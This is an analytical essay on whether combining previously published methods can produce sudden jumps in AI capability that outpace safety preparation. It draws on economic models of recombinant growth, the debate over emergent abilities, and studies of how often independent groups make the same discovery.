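# Can combining old ideas produce sudden jumps in AI capability, faster than safety work can follow?

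## What counts as a combination, a new paradigm and a sudden jump

Artificial intelligence (AI) improves partly because developers spend more on computers and data, and partly because researchers find better methods. Most of these methods reuse techniques that were already published. The transformer, the network design underneath today's chatbots, is one example. A smaller number of methods seem to depend on a new idea. These two kinds of method may give people who prepare safety measures very different amounts of notice. Writing a test for a dangerous ability, building a system to monitor AI in use or passing a regulation takes months at best and often years. That work has a better chance of being ready in time if capability rises slowly and in public view than if it rises fast or out of sight inside one company.

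The key measure is warning time, the time between the first sign of a new capability that outsiders or safety staff could have read and the moment the capability is in use. Much safety testing assumes that such signs exist. Developers test a partly trained or smaller version of a system and infer what the finished one will do. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research into the internal workings of AI models, points out that these tests offer limited assurance about the finished system if a capability can appear after a small increase in size or training time.

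### How developers train and measure a model

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). It consists of billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them to improve the predictions. Researchers measure the computation this takes in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single additions or multiplications. Training the largest GPT-3 model, which OpenAI released in 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, according to *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022).

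Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training. Developers run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust it to predict each next token. Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Reinforcement learning, which usually comes later, rewards the model for good outcomes, such as a correct answer to a mathematics problem. Researchers measure what a model can do using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule.

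To find out what one idea contributed, researchers run an ablation, in which they retrain the system without that component and compare the results. They can express the difference as a compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more computation the old method would need to match the new one. If this gain rises with the amount of computation, the idea is a scale-dependent improvement, and a small experiment will underestimate it or miss it. Wei and colleagues collected several techniques that behave in roughly this way. Asking a model to write out its reasoning step by step beat ordinary prompting only once training reached about 10²³ FLOP. Extra training on written instructions hurt performance on new tasks in models trained with 7 × 10²¹ FLOP or less, but improved it at 10²³ FLOP.

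### Old parts and new parts

A recombination is an advance whose main components had each been published and had worked for some purpose before anyone combined them. A new paradigm is an advance that depends on at least one component that had no working predecessor.

The result of this test depends on how finely we describe the components. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) describes Gutenberg's printing press as a combination of movable type, paper, ink, advances in metallurgy and a wine press. On that list, the press looks like a recombination. But if it could not work without a new alloy for the type, then one essential component was new. If we break the alloy down into lead, tin and antimony, all familiar metals, the press is a recombination again, but so is every other machine ever built. If we treat the whole press as a single component, it has no predecessor at all. The level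 of description therefore has to stay the same from one case to the next.

A technology's parts have no natural bottom level. In *The structure of invention* (2007), the economist W. Brian Arthur observes that the parts are themselves technologies with parts of their own, sometimes five or six layers deep. He considers an invention radically novel if it achieves a purpose by a principle not used for that purpose before. The turbojet qualifies because it replaced the piston and propeller with reactive thrust. Watt's steam engine had a new component, the separate condenser, but still used Newcomen's principle, so it does not qualify. Arthur admits there are grey areas.

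The two tests can give different results. A laser printer is radically novel by Arthur's criterion because it works on a different principle from the line printer it replaced. But it is also a recombination, since lasers and copier drums already worked. The parts are a better guide to warning time, because an outsider could have noticed them once they were published.

Patent records are a practical example of a fixed level. Examiners at the US Patent Office assign each invention codes for the technologies that make it novel, and they relabel old patents whenever they add a code. *Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues, 2014) analyzed these codes on patents from 1790 to 2010. It found that 77% of patents carried at least two codes, and that about 60% of new patents introduced a combination not seen before. New codes became rare after about 1870. *Identifying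 the sources of technological novelty in the process of invention* (2015) also found, using the same kind of data, that inventions mostly combined or reused existing technologies and rarely originated new ones.

This is decent evidence that recombination is the normal way to invent. It is weaker evidence about large advances, since the count gives a trivial patent the same weight as a great one, and the rare new codes could matter far out of proportion to their number. How broad a combination looks also depends on the level of description. The patent on recombinant DNA combines 24 of the patent office's roughly 161,000 codes, but it looks fairly narrow at the level of the office's 474 broad classes, because 20 of those codes belong to one class. Billington found in *That's classified! Inventing a new patent taxonomy* that statistical results about patents change with the classification scheme.

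In AI, it makes sense to count a published method as one idea. This can be a network design, a training objective or a way of generating data that somebody described and showed to work. Matrix multiplication is too basic to count, because every system uses it. If all of deep learning counted as one idea, almost nothing would be new.

### Jumps and slope changes

People call progress sudden when they mean either a jump or a slope change. A jump is progress that arrives at once and equals many years of progress at the earlier rate. A slope change is a lasting rise in the rate of progress, with no jump in the level.

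AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, written for a survey of past technologies, defines the size of a jump as the gain divided by the previous yearly rate, minus the years that actually passed. For example, if a measure stood at 600 units five years ago, had been rising by 2 units a year, and now reaches 800, the gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate. It took five years, so the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts records jumps of more than ten years and treats those above a hundred as large. Because the elapsed time is subtracted, the jump is zero if nothing happens for a century and then the century's expected progress arrives at once.

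These cut-offs suit ships and buildings better than AI. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. Before April 2024, the best score rose by about 8 points a year. At that rate, a ten-year jump would put a model 80 points above the trend, while only 20 points separate Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) from GPT-5 (2025). People preparing safety tests should not wait for a jump that large, because a two-year jump would already overtake any test that takes 18 months to build.

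After April 2024 the index rose by about 15 points a year. A slope change like that is gentler at first than a jump. After one year, the best model is 7 points above the old trend line, which is less than a year of progress at the old rate. After three years it is 21 points above, or about 2.6 years of progress. A slope change therefore leaves some time to react, but it is also harder to recognise, because one good result could be luck. AI Impacts starts a new, faster trend only at the third data point, and waiting for that confirmation takes up some of the time to react.

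A jump can also come with a change in slope. *I. The search for discontinuities* describes the Pyramid of Djoser in Egypt as a jump in building height that began a faster trend. The trend then stopped, and nothing overtook the tallest pyramid for nearly four thousand years. AI may have had a smaller case. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of AI capability. Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) and one for other models, fitted three of the measures best. The reasoning line starts higher and climbs two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves also fitted individual measures well, so the data do not establish that there was a jump and a change in slope. The three measures lean heavily on mathematics and programming, and the fourth, which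 gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

All of this arithmetic assumes that a point represents the same amount of ability everywhere on the scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* disputes that. The ECI is like IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 need not be the same amount of ability as the step from 85 to 100. A bend in the curve could therefore come partly from uneven spacing on the scale. Years of progress at the previous rate is still a helpful unit, but any flaws in the scale affect it too. A jump that appears on several different kinds of measure deserves more trust than one that appears on a single index.

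### Gains that look sudden because a test has a pass mark

A test score can also seem to jump suddenly while the underlying skill improves steadily. Suppose an answer has five tokens and the test gives credit only if all five are right. If the model gets each token right with probability *p*, and the errors are independent, it passes with probability *p*⁵. That is 3% at *p* = 0.5, 17% at 0.7, 59% at 0.9 and 90% at 0.98.

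This was the centre of a dispute that ran from 2022 to 2024. Wei and colleagues had given the name "emergent" to abilities that are absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, so that nobody could have predicted them by extending the trend. Arithmetic was a favourite example. In figures that Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, repeat, a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of three-digit additions right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. (The last step is a thirteenfold increase in size with nothing in between, which makes any curve look steep.)

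Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the apparent jumps came from the scoring. More than 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on one large benchmark collection appeared under two all-or-nothing scores. GPT-3's arithmetic improved smoothly when they rescored it with partial credit, and with more test questions they found that even the small models did better than chance. Wei and colleagues had themselves warned that exact-match scoring could disguise gradual gains, though they thought this explanation was incomplete.

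Pass-mark scoring does not fully explain sudden jumps. For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models on the same data. On a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, accuracy stayed at about 25%, the level expected from guessing, until pretraining loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to climb. The same pattern appeared when they measured the probability each model gave to the right answer, a score with no pass mark. Performance rose gradually once loss fell below the threshold, but a forecaster looking only at models with losses above 2.2 would have seen no improvement.

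Later work examined the role of chance. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes experiments that trained many copies of the same small model, differing only in their random starting values. The copies fell into two clusters, those that learned the task and those that failed, even when performance was measured with a continuous score. The share that succeeded rose smoothly with model size, so a single expensive training run could look like a leap even though the odds of success had been rising gradually. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) also reports sharp gains at random times within single training runs, when the model learns which earlier words it needs to use for a task. However, Berti and colleagues cite a re-analysis of two public leaderboards, with 1,186 and 4,569 models, that found no sharp transition on any of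 twelve benchmarks. Broad averages seem to improve smoothly even when particular skills improve suddenly.

The pass-mark effect is partly good news for safety work, because a partial-credit score can show an ability improving before it reaches the pass mark. This helps only if somebody measures the right thing beforehand and knows roughly where the threshold lies. Some thresholds also come from the real world rather than the test. In Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, Jason Wei answered the critics that in arithmetic the right answer is all that matters. The same is true of code meant to break into a computer, which may do no harm with nine of its ten steps correct until the tenth is correct too.

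### Continuity of design and continuity of performance

Continuity of design means that a new method grew out of the one it replaced, while continuity of performance means that its results stayed close to the trend. A method can have either one without the other.

The switch from horses to cars was a complete break in design but a much smaller one in performance, because early cars were only modestly better than horses at moving people. This pattern may be common. A new line of technology often starts out bad, its builders improve it for years, and buyers switch when it becomes slightly better than the old one. The record of best performance then looks smooth, so any early warning has to come from prototypes that are still unimpressive.

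The steamship *Great Eastern* shows the opposite case. It weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, according to *I. The search for discontinuities*, but it was only a much bigger version of the iron steamships that already existed. In AI, a developer that spends ten times as much on its next model can depart from the trend in the same way without any new ideas.

A design that combines old ideas also doesn't necessarily build on the design before it. The laser printer was made of known parts, but none of them came from the line printer, so an engineer who had studied only line printers would have had no reason to expect it.

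## What economic models of recombination say about growth and jumps

When inventors combine old parts, the result can become a part of later inventions. The number of combinations left to try therefore grows much faster than the number of inventions. Economists have used this fact to explain both the long period of slow growth in economic history and the steady growth of the past century. They built their models to describe whole economies, not AI, but we can use them to see when a growing stock of ideas produces steady growth and when it produces more abrupt change.

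### Pairs of ideas and the cost of testing them

In *Recombinant Growth*, Weitzman (1998) compared research to an agricultural station that crosses existing plants to get better ones. In his model, each of *A* ideas can pair with *A* − 1 others, which makes *A*(*A* − 1)/2 distinct pairs. A fixed share of these pairs are useful, and each useful pair joins the stock as a new idea. A new idea can pair with every idea already in the stock, so adding one to a stock of *A* creates *A* new pairs.

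The essay *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* illustrates this with 100 starting ideas and a success rate of 1%. Carrying the sum forward, and rounding down each time, gives these figures:

| Round | Ideas at the start | Untested pairs | New ideas | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 4,950 | 49 | 49% |
| 1 | 149 | 6,076 | 60 | 40% |
| 2 | 209 | 10,710 | 107 | 51% |
| 3 | 316 | 28,034 | 280 | 89% |
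| 4 | 596 | 127,540 | 1,275 | 214% |
| 5 | 1,871 | 1,572,075 | 15,720 | 840% |
| 6 | 17,591 | 152,963,460 | 1,529,634 | 8,696% |

Growth dips in round 1 because round 0 worked through a backlog of every pair among the original 100 ideas. An observer who stopped after round 2 would have seen growth of roughly 50% a round and had little reason to expect 840% three rounds later.

Whether growth continues depends heavily on the size of the starting stock. If 1% of pairs yield a new idea, an idea added to a stock of *A* leads to about *A*/100 more, so above 100 ideas, each new idea leads to more than one other on average. Ten ideas make 45 pairs, which yield less than half a success on average, and the process dies out.

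The model so far assumes that testing is free. Weitzman's main point was that growth is limited by how many possible ideas can be turned into usable ones, because there are always plenty of possible ones. The essay adds a cost of $1 million per test. The US economy produced about $21 trillion in 2020, so it could have paid for 21 million tests if it had done nothing else. Round 5 would cost $1.6 trillion, which is affordable, but round 6 would cost $153 trillion. From then on, the number of possible pairs no longer matters, and progress depends on how many tests the economy can pay for. Successful ideas raise income, part of which pays for more tests, and growth settles at a constant percentage rate.

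Tsur and Zemel (2006), in *Endogenous Recombinant Growth*, set out the algebra. Let *H* be the number of new pairs in a period, *Y* the economy's output and *s* the share of output that goes to research. Spending per pair is then *sY*/*H*. The chance that a pair succeeds rises with this spending and is zero if nobody spends anything. When *H* is enormous, spending per pair is tiny, and the chance of success is very nearly *c* × *sY*/*H*, where *c* is the number of successes per dollar at low spending. Multiplying by the number of pairs gives

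new ideas ≈ *H* × *c* × *sY*/*H* = *c* × *sY*

and *H* cancels out.

In this model, cheaper testing causes a slope change. A higher *c* permanently raises the growth rate. If capital earns a third of income, and the shares of income going to research and saving stay fixed, doubling *c* raises the long-run growth rate by about 59%.

The model may understate the chance of a jump, though. *H* counts only pairs that became possible in the current period, so it leaves out earlier pairs that nobody examined properly. Real researchers can go back to them. If testing suddenly took much less effort, for instance because AI agents did it, researchers could work through years of neglected combinations in a short time.

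### Combinations of any size

Useful combinations can have more than two parts. The biologist Stuart Kauffman uses the term "adjacent possible" for everything that is one step away from what already exists. Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2022), in *The TAP equation*, study an equation that counts combinations of every size:

*M*ₜ₊₁ = *M*ₜ(1 − *μ*) + Σ *α*ᵢ × C(*M*ₜ, *i*), with *i* running from 2 to *M*ₜ

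*M*ₜ is the number of objects at step *t*, and *μ* is the share that becomes obsolete at each step. C(*M*ₜ, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* objects out of *M*ₜ, and *α*ᵢ is the share of those choices that produce something new. If *α* is the same for combinations of every size, the sum is *α*(2ᴹ − *M* − 1), where 2ᴹ − *M* − 1 is the number of subsets with two or more objects. If *α* = 1 and nothing becomes obsolete, 2 objects become 3, then 7, then 127, then about 10³⁸.

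When *α* is small, the count stays nearly flat for a long time before it rises suddenly. With *α* = 0.01 and two objects at the start, the count takes 85 steps to pass ten billion. The third object takes about 52 of those steps to appear, and the fourth about 16 more. Around step 80 there are still only about seven objects. With *α* = 0.0001, the count takes 7,800 steps to pass ten billion, and the final rise is just as abrupt.

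The curve has this shape because each new object at least doubles the number of possible combinations, since it can replace some other object in any of them. Each wait for a new object is therefore at most half as long as the one before. Waits of 1, ½, ¼ and so on add up to 2, so an unlimited number of objects can be added within twice the first wait. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) gives a continuous-time version in which the count reaches infinity at a definite date, and starting with one more object halves the time until then.

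In a variant of the equation that matters more for warning time, objects also improve one at a time, at 1% per step, and combinations succeed only one time in a million. The count grows steadily at 1% until about step 210, when there are around 17 objects, and then it explodes. Cortês and colleagues write that the steady growth gives "essentially no warning", and they conclude that nobody could predict the date of the explosion until it had begun.

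That conclusion holds for someone who sees only the curve. The paper's estimate of step 210 needs little more than the starting count and the two success rates, so someone who had measured those rates could have calculated the date in advance. Measuring a one-in-a-million rate would take a great many failed trials, but it could give warning when extending a trend line would not.

Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History*, used an earlier form of the equation to explain the Industrial Revolution. In their model, people can modify single goods or combine up to four. They started it with 50 or 88 kinds of goods in the year 1 and matched its output to estimates of world production up to 2015. They argue that the takeoff needed no special cause, such as English institutions or religion, because people had tinkered in the same way for at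 least 200,000 years and a takeoff was bound to happen somewhere.

The model's match with history is weak evidence, because the model has nine values to set and takes population from the historical record instead of predicting it. The history it matches has one sharp bend, so many other equations with such a bend could fit it too.

The equation also leaves out the cost of testing combinations, which is central to Weitzman's model. Every combination gets a chance at every step, however many there are. Cortês and colleagues mention a possible version in which the number of inventors limits how many combinations can be tried, but leave it for later work. Without such a limit, the equation describes explosive growth in a world with unlimited capacity for testing.

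### When only the best combination counts

*Recipes and Economic Growth*, the paper by Jones that describes the printing press as a combination, treats ideas differently. In the pairs model, an idea is either useful or useless. But a light bulb is valuable mainly because it is better than a candle. Jones therefore gives every combination, or recipe, a productivity drawn at random from a distribution, and assumes that people use only the best one found so far. Most recipes are bad. (The economist George Akerlof reportedly compared them to chicken ice cream.)

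If each of *N* ingredients can be in a recipe or left out, there are 2ᴺ recipes. After *K* randomly chosen recipes have been tried, the chance that the next one sets a record is about 1/*K*, whatever the distribution of recipe quality, because each recipe is equally likely to be the best. How much the record improves depends on the distribution's upper tail, meaning how quickly recipes become rare as quality rises.

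If the chance that a recipe's productivity exceeds *x* is e⁻ˣ (an exponential tail), the best of *K* recipes averages about ln *K* + 0.58. Each extra ingredient doubles the number of recipes but adds only about 0.69 to the expected best. Twenty ingredients give 1,048,576 recipes and an expected best of 14.4. Forty ingredients give about 1.1 trillion recipes, roughly a million times as many, and an expected best of 28.3, roughly twice as high.

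This gives steady growth without assuming any limit on testing. If the number of ingredients grows by 2% a year, the best recipe also improves by about 2% a year. The number of possible recipes grows far faster, but the best one so far also becomes far harder to beat, and the two effects cancel out.

They do not cancel for every distribution. With a lognormal distribution, which has a somewhat thicker tail, the growth rate keeps rising. With a Gompertz distribution, which has a thinner tail, the best recipe improves by a fixed amount each year, so percentage growth falls towards zero.

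The model's weak point is the testing of recipes. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* points out that growth would slow down if examining each recipe cost money, because the number of recipes needed grows faster than any budget. Just 266 ideas can form about 10⁸⁰ combinations, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Jones suggests that researchers can discard bad recipes almost at once and spend their time on the few good ones, much as chess grandmasters ignore most legal moves.

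A cheap trial can plausibly rule out chicken ice cream, but it would also reject some of the best AI methods whose benefits appear only in large training runs. In an earlier version of the paper, Jones also notes that the number of recipes could grow even faster than 2ᴺ if every new idea became an ingredient, and he calls the ability to evaluate ideas "the decisive constraint". He and Weitzman therefore agree that evaluating ideas is the bottleneck, but differ over how much each test costs.

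### Whether a new record is a step or a leap

Jones wrote about long-run growth and did not work out the chance of a sudden jump, but his assumptions are enough to do so. Suppose the best recipe so far has productivity *z* and a new one beats it. With an exponential tail, the chance that it wins by more than *x* is

e⁻⁽ᶻ⁺ˣ⁾ / e⁻ᶻ = e⁻ˣ

A new record exceeds the old one by 1 unit on average, however high the old one was. That is a 7% improvement on a record of 14.4 and a 3.5% improvement on a record of 28.3.

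A Pareto tail is thicker. The chance of exceeding *x* is *x*⁻ᵃ, and a smaller exponent *a* means that extreme values are more common. If a new recipe beats the record *z*, the chance that it is at least *r* times as good is

(*rz*)⁻ᵃ / *z*⁻ᵃ = *r*⁻ᵃ

The old record cancels out again, but this time the proportional gain stays the same. The chance of a tenfold improvement is 10⁻ᵃ.

| Tail | New record is at least double the old one | New record is at least ten times the old one | Typical gain from testing 1,000 times as many recipes |
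|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, old record 14.4 | 1 in 1.8 million | practically never | 1.5 times |
| Pareto, *a* = 3 | 12.5% | 0.1% | 10 times |
| Pareto, *a* = 2 | 25% | 1% | 32 times |
| Pareto, *a* = 1 | 50% | 10% | 1,000 times |

The thickness of the tail therefore determines whether combination produces small steps or large leaps, and what would happen if the limit on testing suddenly loosened. A thousandfold increase in testing improves the best recipe by about half if the tail is exponential, but could transform the field if the tail is Pareto.

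A large gain is a jump only if it equals many years of progress at the usual rate. A tenfold gain equals 116 years of progress on a measure that grows by 2% a year, but only 3.3 years on one that doubles every year. A thick tail of large gains also makes the usual trend steeper, because the trend consists of these gains.

With a Pareto tail, if the number of tested recipes grows at a constant rate, the exponent *a* drops out of the calculation. The average record then advances the field by as many years of progress as the average wait between records. By the AI Impacts formula, about 7% of records would be jumps of more than two years in a field that averages one record a year, and about 1 in 44,000 would be jumps of more than ten years. In a field that averages one record a decade, 18% would be jumps of more than ten years. Large jumps of this kind are therefore expected mainly in fields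 where records are rare.

### What the evidence supports

US economic growth has stayed at roughly 2% a year for 150 years, according to *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. This is evidence against an unchecked combinatorial explosion so far, but we can't infer from it what has prevented one. Either costly testing or thin tails would produce steady growth. Steady growth also follows from an older theory by the economist Samuel Kortum, in which the tail is Pareto and the number of ideas people try grows at a constant rate.

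Jones tests the thin-tailed theory against Kortum's by counting valuable ideas. Steady growth needs only a constant number of ideas each year if they are typically large, as in Kortum's theory, but a rising number if they are small, as in the thin-tailed theory. US inventors received around 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985, which fits Kortum's theory. But the total, including foreign inventors, had reached 390,000 by 2019. A separate count of breakthrough patents, which differ from earlier patents and resemble later ones, rose more than twentyfold over the century. Economic growth did not speed up to match, so the typical idea seems to be small.

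The patent counts also have problems. Changes in the law may explain part of the rise, and the number of breakthrough patents was fairly flat from 1950 to 1980, then rose about eightfold by 2002.

Steady growth in a whole economy is also poor evidence about any single technology, because leaps in one industry disappear in the average. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* gives the example of a desktop computer, which has 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s. People have not become 100 million times more productive, because other parts of their work limit total output. A jump in AI capability could likewise barely show up in the growth figures for years.

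In *Innovation through Recombination*, Teng (2025) measured recombination directly in the drug industry. Chemists can break a small drug molecule down into functional groups, which are standard pieces that govern its properties, so every drug can be described at the same level of detail. Among new anti-allergy drugs from 1990 to 2010, 79% combined known groups in a new way and 13% introduced a new group. More than half of the recombinations used a group that another firm had pioneered and that was new to the firm developing the drug.

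Drugs with new groups were worth more, though. Among drugs that reached clinical trials, they drew a stronger stock-market response and more citations from later patents. Teng also fitted a growth model to the data, and removing recombination from it cut growth by 80% in the short run and to zero in the long run. The long-run result depends heavily on the model's assumption that new groups become ever harder to find. Still, the drug data are consistent with recombination producing most innovations and the rare new part being worth more than the average combination. The data cover a single class of drugs, and Teng describes the evidence on combinatorial growth in general as thin.

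The most important assumptions in these models remain untested for AI. Jones treats every recipe as an independent draw, even when two recipes share 19 of their 20 ingredients. But AI techniques overlap, and using two that fix the same weakness may help little more than using one. Ablations can measure this overlap. Jones also assumes that all recipes, past and future, come from one fixed distribution. The pairs example assumes that the success rate never changes. Growth can stop if combining ideas gets harder as they become more complicated, or accelerate without limit if it gets easier.

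None of these papers estimates how thick the tail is for AI methods, and the answer would depend on the unit of measurement. Jones notes that if the logarithm of a quantity has an exponential tail, the quantity itself has a Pareto tail. Suppose the gains from new records on a benchmark index are exponentially distributed with an average of one point, and each point is equivalent to a tenfold increase in computation. Progress on the index would look like a series of modest steps, but 37% of the same records would be jumps of tenfold or more when measured as compute-equivalent gain.

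## How often separate groups make the same discovery

If the timing of an advance depends largely on when its ingredients are published, people or groups who have read the same papers should often make it independently at about the same time. Sociologists call such discoveries multiples. How often multiples occur gives some idea of how much an advance depends on one particular group and how long the first group is likely to be the only one with it.

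### Lists of famous cases

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of nearly 150 multiples (discoveries or inventions made independently by more than one person or group), collected from scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks. Well-known multiples include calculus (Newton and Leibniz), natural selection (Darwin and Wallace) and the telephone (Bell and Gray). According to AcaWiki's summary of their paper, *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, Ogburn and Thomas concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions exist, regardless of who makes it, but that nobody can know it in advance.

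The sociologist Robert Merton went further in a 1961 paper based on 264 cases, claiming that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*). On this view, many discoveries have a single discoverer only because everyone else stopped when the result appeared in print. Kevin Kelly's essay *Progression of the Inevitable* describes how the mathematician Jacques Hadamard dropped a set of questions after seeing several authors start on the same line of work. This surely happens, but the explanation makes Merton's claim hard to test, because any discovery with one discoverer can be explained as a multiple that publication cut short.

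The lists cannot give a rate of multiple discovery, because their compilers did not count the discoveries that only one person made. The compilers also grouped inventions loosely. Ogburn and Thomas treated the steamboat as one invention with five claimants, whose boats first ran between 1783 and 1807. Kelly cites a history that names 23 inventors of incandescent bulbs before Edison, and considers the bulb inevitable but Edison's carbonized bamboo filament an accident. Whether two inventions count as the same depends on how much detail we use to describe them, as does whether an invention counts as a recombination.

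Priority disputes distort the record too. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, noted that rivalry leads scientists to hide their early work and rush into print. Hidden work makes independence hard to prove later. In a dispute, the earlier claimant gains by calling the two discoveries the same, and the later one gains by calling them different. People also fight mainly over valuable discoveries, so the lists probably miss many minor multiples. Several disputes over AI discoveries in mathematics and biology in 2026 concern whether two groups had an idea independently or one got it from the other.

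### Rates from whole populations of ideas

Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews studies that start from a whole population of papers or patents instead of a list of striking cases.

| Evidence | What counted as the same discovery | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of 1,947 academic scientists, 1966 | Scientists' own judgement that somebody had anticipated their work | About 2.5% of projects |
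| Protein structures, 1999–2017 | Separate teams working on closely related proteins at the same time | 2.9% of proteins |
| New technical words in evolutionary medicine, 2007–2011 | More than one paper introducing the same word in the same year | 5.6% of words |
| Biomedical papers | Two papers that later authors often cite side by side | About 0.03% of papers |
| US patent disputes, 1998–2014 | Two applications for substantively the same invention | 0.02% of patents |

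The survey figure is an estimate. In the survey, 63% of scientists said that somebody had anticipated them at least once in their career, but only 1.2% said it had happened on their current project. Clancy doubled the 1.2%, assuming that the average project was half finished. The protein figure is the most reliable of the five. Structural biologists deposit their models in a shared database before they publish, so the database also includes teams that another team beat to publication. The figure for words is probably too high, because it includes authors who used their own new word in two papers. The biomedical figure is probably too low, because the method can only detect papers with several citations.

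These rates are for typical ideas, and important ones attract more people. The most popular group of related proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Papers on proteins that several teams had solved received 26 citations in five years, against 17 for the others. Clancy concludes that multiple discovery is fairly common when people can see beforehand that an idea will matter, and rare otherwise. This explains why the jet engine, the integrated circuit and the light bulb, the opening examples in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, each had more than one inventor, while a random patent almost never does.

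Newer studies look for simultaneous discoveries in citation networks, and their results depend heavily on how they match papers. Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025), in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, paired physics papers from the same year that later work had used in the most similar way. They checked 80 highly cited papers by hand and found that only 34 were independent discoveries. In another 30, the same authors had spread one finding over several papers. *The survival of scientific stylization* (2023) instead requires two papers from the same year to have no authors in common and at least half of their references in common. That rule excludes findings split by the same authors, but it tests whether papers drew on the same earlier work more than whether they reached the same result.

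*Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) used a looser rule, counting influential papers as a multiple if they displaced the same earlier paper. One of its examples is the double helix of DNA, which Watson and Crick proposed in 1953 and Franklin and Gosling supported the same year. But Watson and Crick had seen some of Franklin's X-ray data, so the two papers were hardly independent.

The one comparable count for AI comes from Huang (2026), in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, who examined 36,113 submissions to ICLR, a leading AI conference, and found 162 candidate pairs, of which only four were on the same topic. Huang estimates that simultaneous discoveries are about ten times rarer in AI than in physics, and suggests this is because papers appear online so quickly that a group that might have made a discovery second reads about it first and cites it. If so,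 the count is low because groups copy each other quickly, not because few were close to the same discovery. The count also leaves out methods that companies never submitted to the conference.

### Ripe ingredients and chance

One explanation of multiples is that the ingredients for a discovery have become available. The writer Brian Potter, in an extract in (Roughly) Daily (2025), suggests that when something new becomes possible, many people think of similar uses for it. The best evidence comes from groups that could not talk to each other. Kelly describes how six teams in France, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States each derived the four-factor formula, which engineers use to work out whether a nuclear chain reaction can sustain itself. Wartime secrecy kept most of them apart, but all of them had started from the discovery of nuclear fission, which became public in early 1939.

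The other explanation is chance. If many people search and each has a small probability of success, some ideas will have several discoverers and others none. When the average number of discoverers per idea is *λ*, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of exactly *k* discoverers as

*λ*ᵏe⁻*ᵞ* / *k*!, where the exponent *ᵞ* is equal to *λ*

The chance of no discoverer is therefore e^(−*λ*), and the chance of exactly one is *λ*e^(−*λ*). Among discoveries that somebody makes, the share with only one discoverer is *λ* / (e^*λ* − 1), and the rest are multiples.

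| Average discoverers per idea | Ideas that nobody finds | Share of discoveries that are multiples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 94% | 3% |
| 1 | 37% | 42% |
| 3 | 5% | 84% |

A high rate of multiples means that researchers make almost all the possible discoveries in a period. A 3% rate, as with the proteins, would mean that they miss most of them.

The psychologist Dean Simonton collected more than 1,400 discoveries made independently by two or more people or groups, and found that the number of discoverers per discovery fitted a Poisson distribution. Li and colleagues re-examined Simonton's and Merton's lists and found more discoveries with many discoverers than a Poisson distribution predicts. With a mean of 1, the distribution predicts 360 times as many discoveries with two discoverers as with six.

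A likely reason for the misfit is that ideas do not all have the same average. Suppose that 1% of ideas look promising and attract 3 discoverers on average, while the other 99% attract 0.06. About 14% of all discoveries are then multiples, and the promising 1% of ideas account for more than four-fifths of them. (Compilers of lists may also notice a discovery more readily if it has six claimants.)

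The two explanations are compatible: new ingredients raise the average number of groups that make a discovery, and chance determines which groups succeed and how many. But available ingredients are not enough if nobody is looking for a way to combine them. The ingredients of the maser, the forerunner of the laser, were available for decades before the physicist Charles Townes combined them, according to a history that Potter cites in (Roughly) Daily. Merton pointed out that the lists of multiple discoveries leave out everyone who worked on a problem and failed. We therefore do not know how many searchers it takes to make a discovery likely, and reducing their number could delay it.

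Periods when scientists were cut off from each other also count against strong claims that discoveries are inevitable. After the First World War broke out, journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and Clancy reports that the topics of scientific papers on the two sides drifted further apart each year. When the Soviet Union opened up, a Soviet colleague helped the American mathematician Persi Diaconis with a problem that 20 years of effort had not solved. Clancy calculates that if someone else has a 2–3% chance of discovering an idea each year, there is a 54–67% chance that nobody else will publish it within 20 years. At 10% a year, which may be more accurate for important ideas, that falls to 12%.

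### How long the first group stays alone

Suppose five groups start searching once the last ingredient appears, and each succeeds at a constant rate of 0.5 a year. A single group would take two years on average. Five groups have a combined rate of 2.5 a year, so the first discovery comes after 1/2.5 = 0.4 years on average. The four remaining groups have a combined rate of 2 a year, so the second discovery comes 1/2 = 0.5 years later on average.

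| Groups searching | Average wait for the first discovery | Average head start | Delay if one group never searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 year | 2 years | 1 year |
| 5 | 0.4 years | 0.5 years | 0.1 years |
| 10 | 0.2 years | 0.22 years | 0.02 years |

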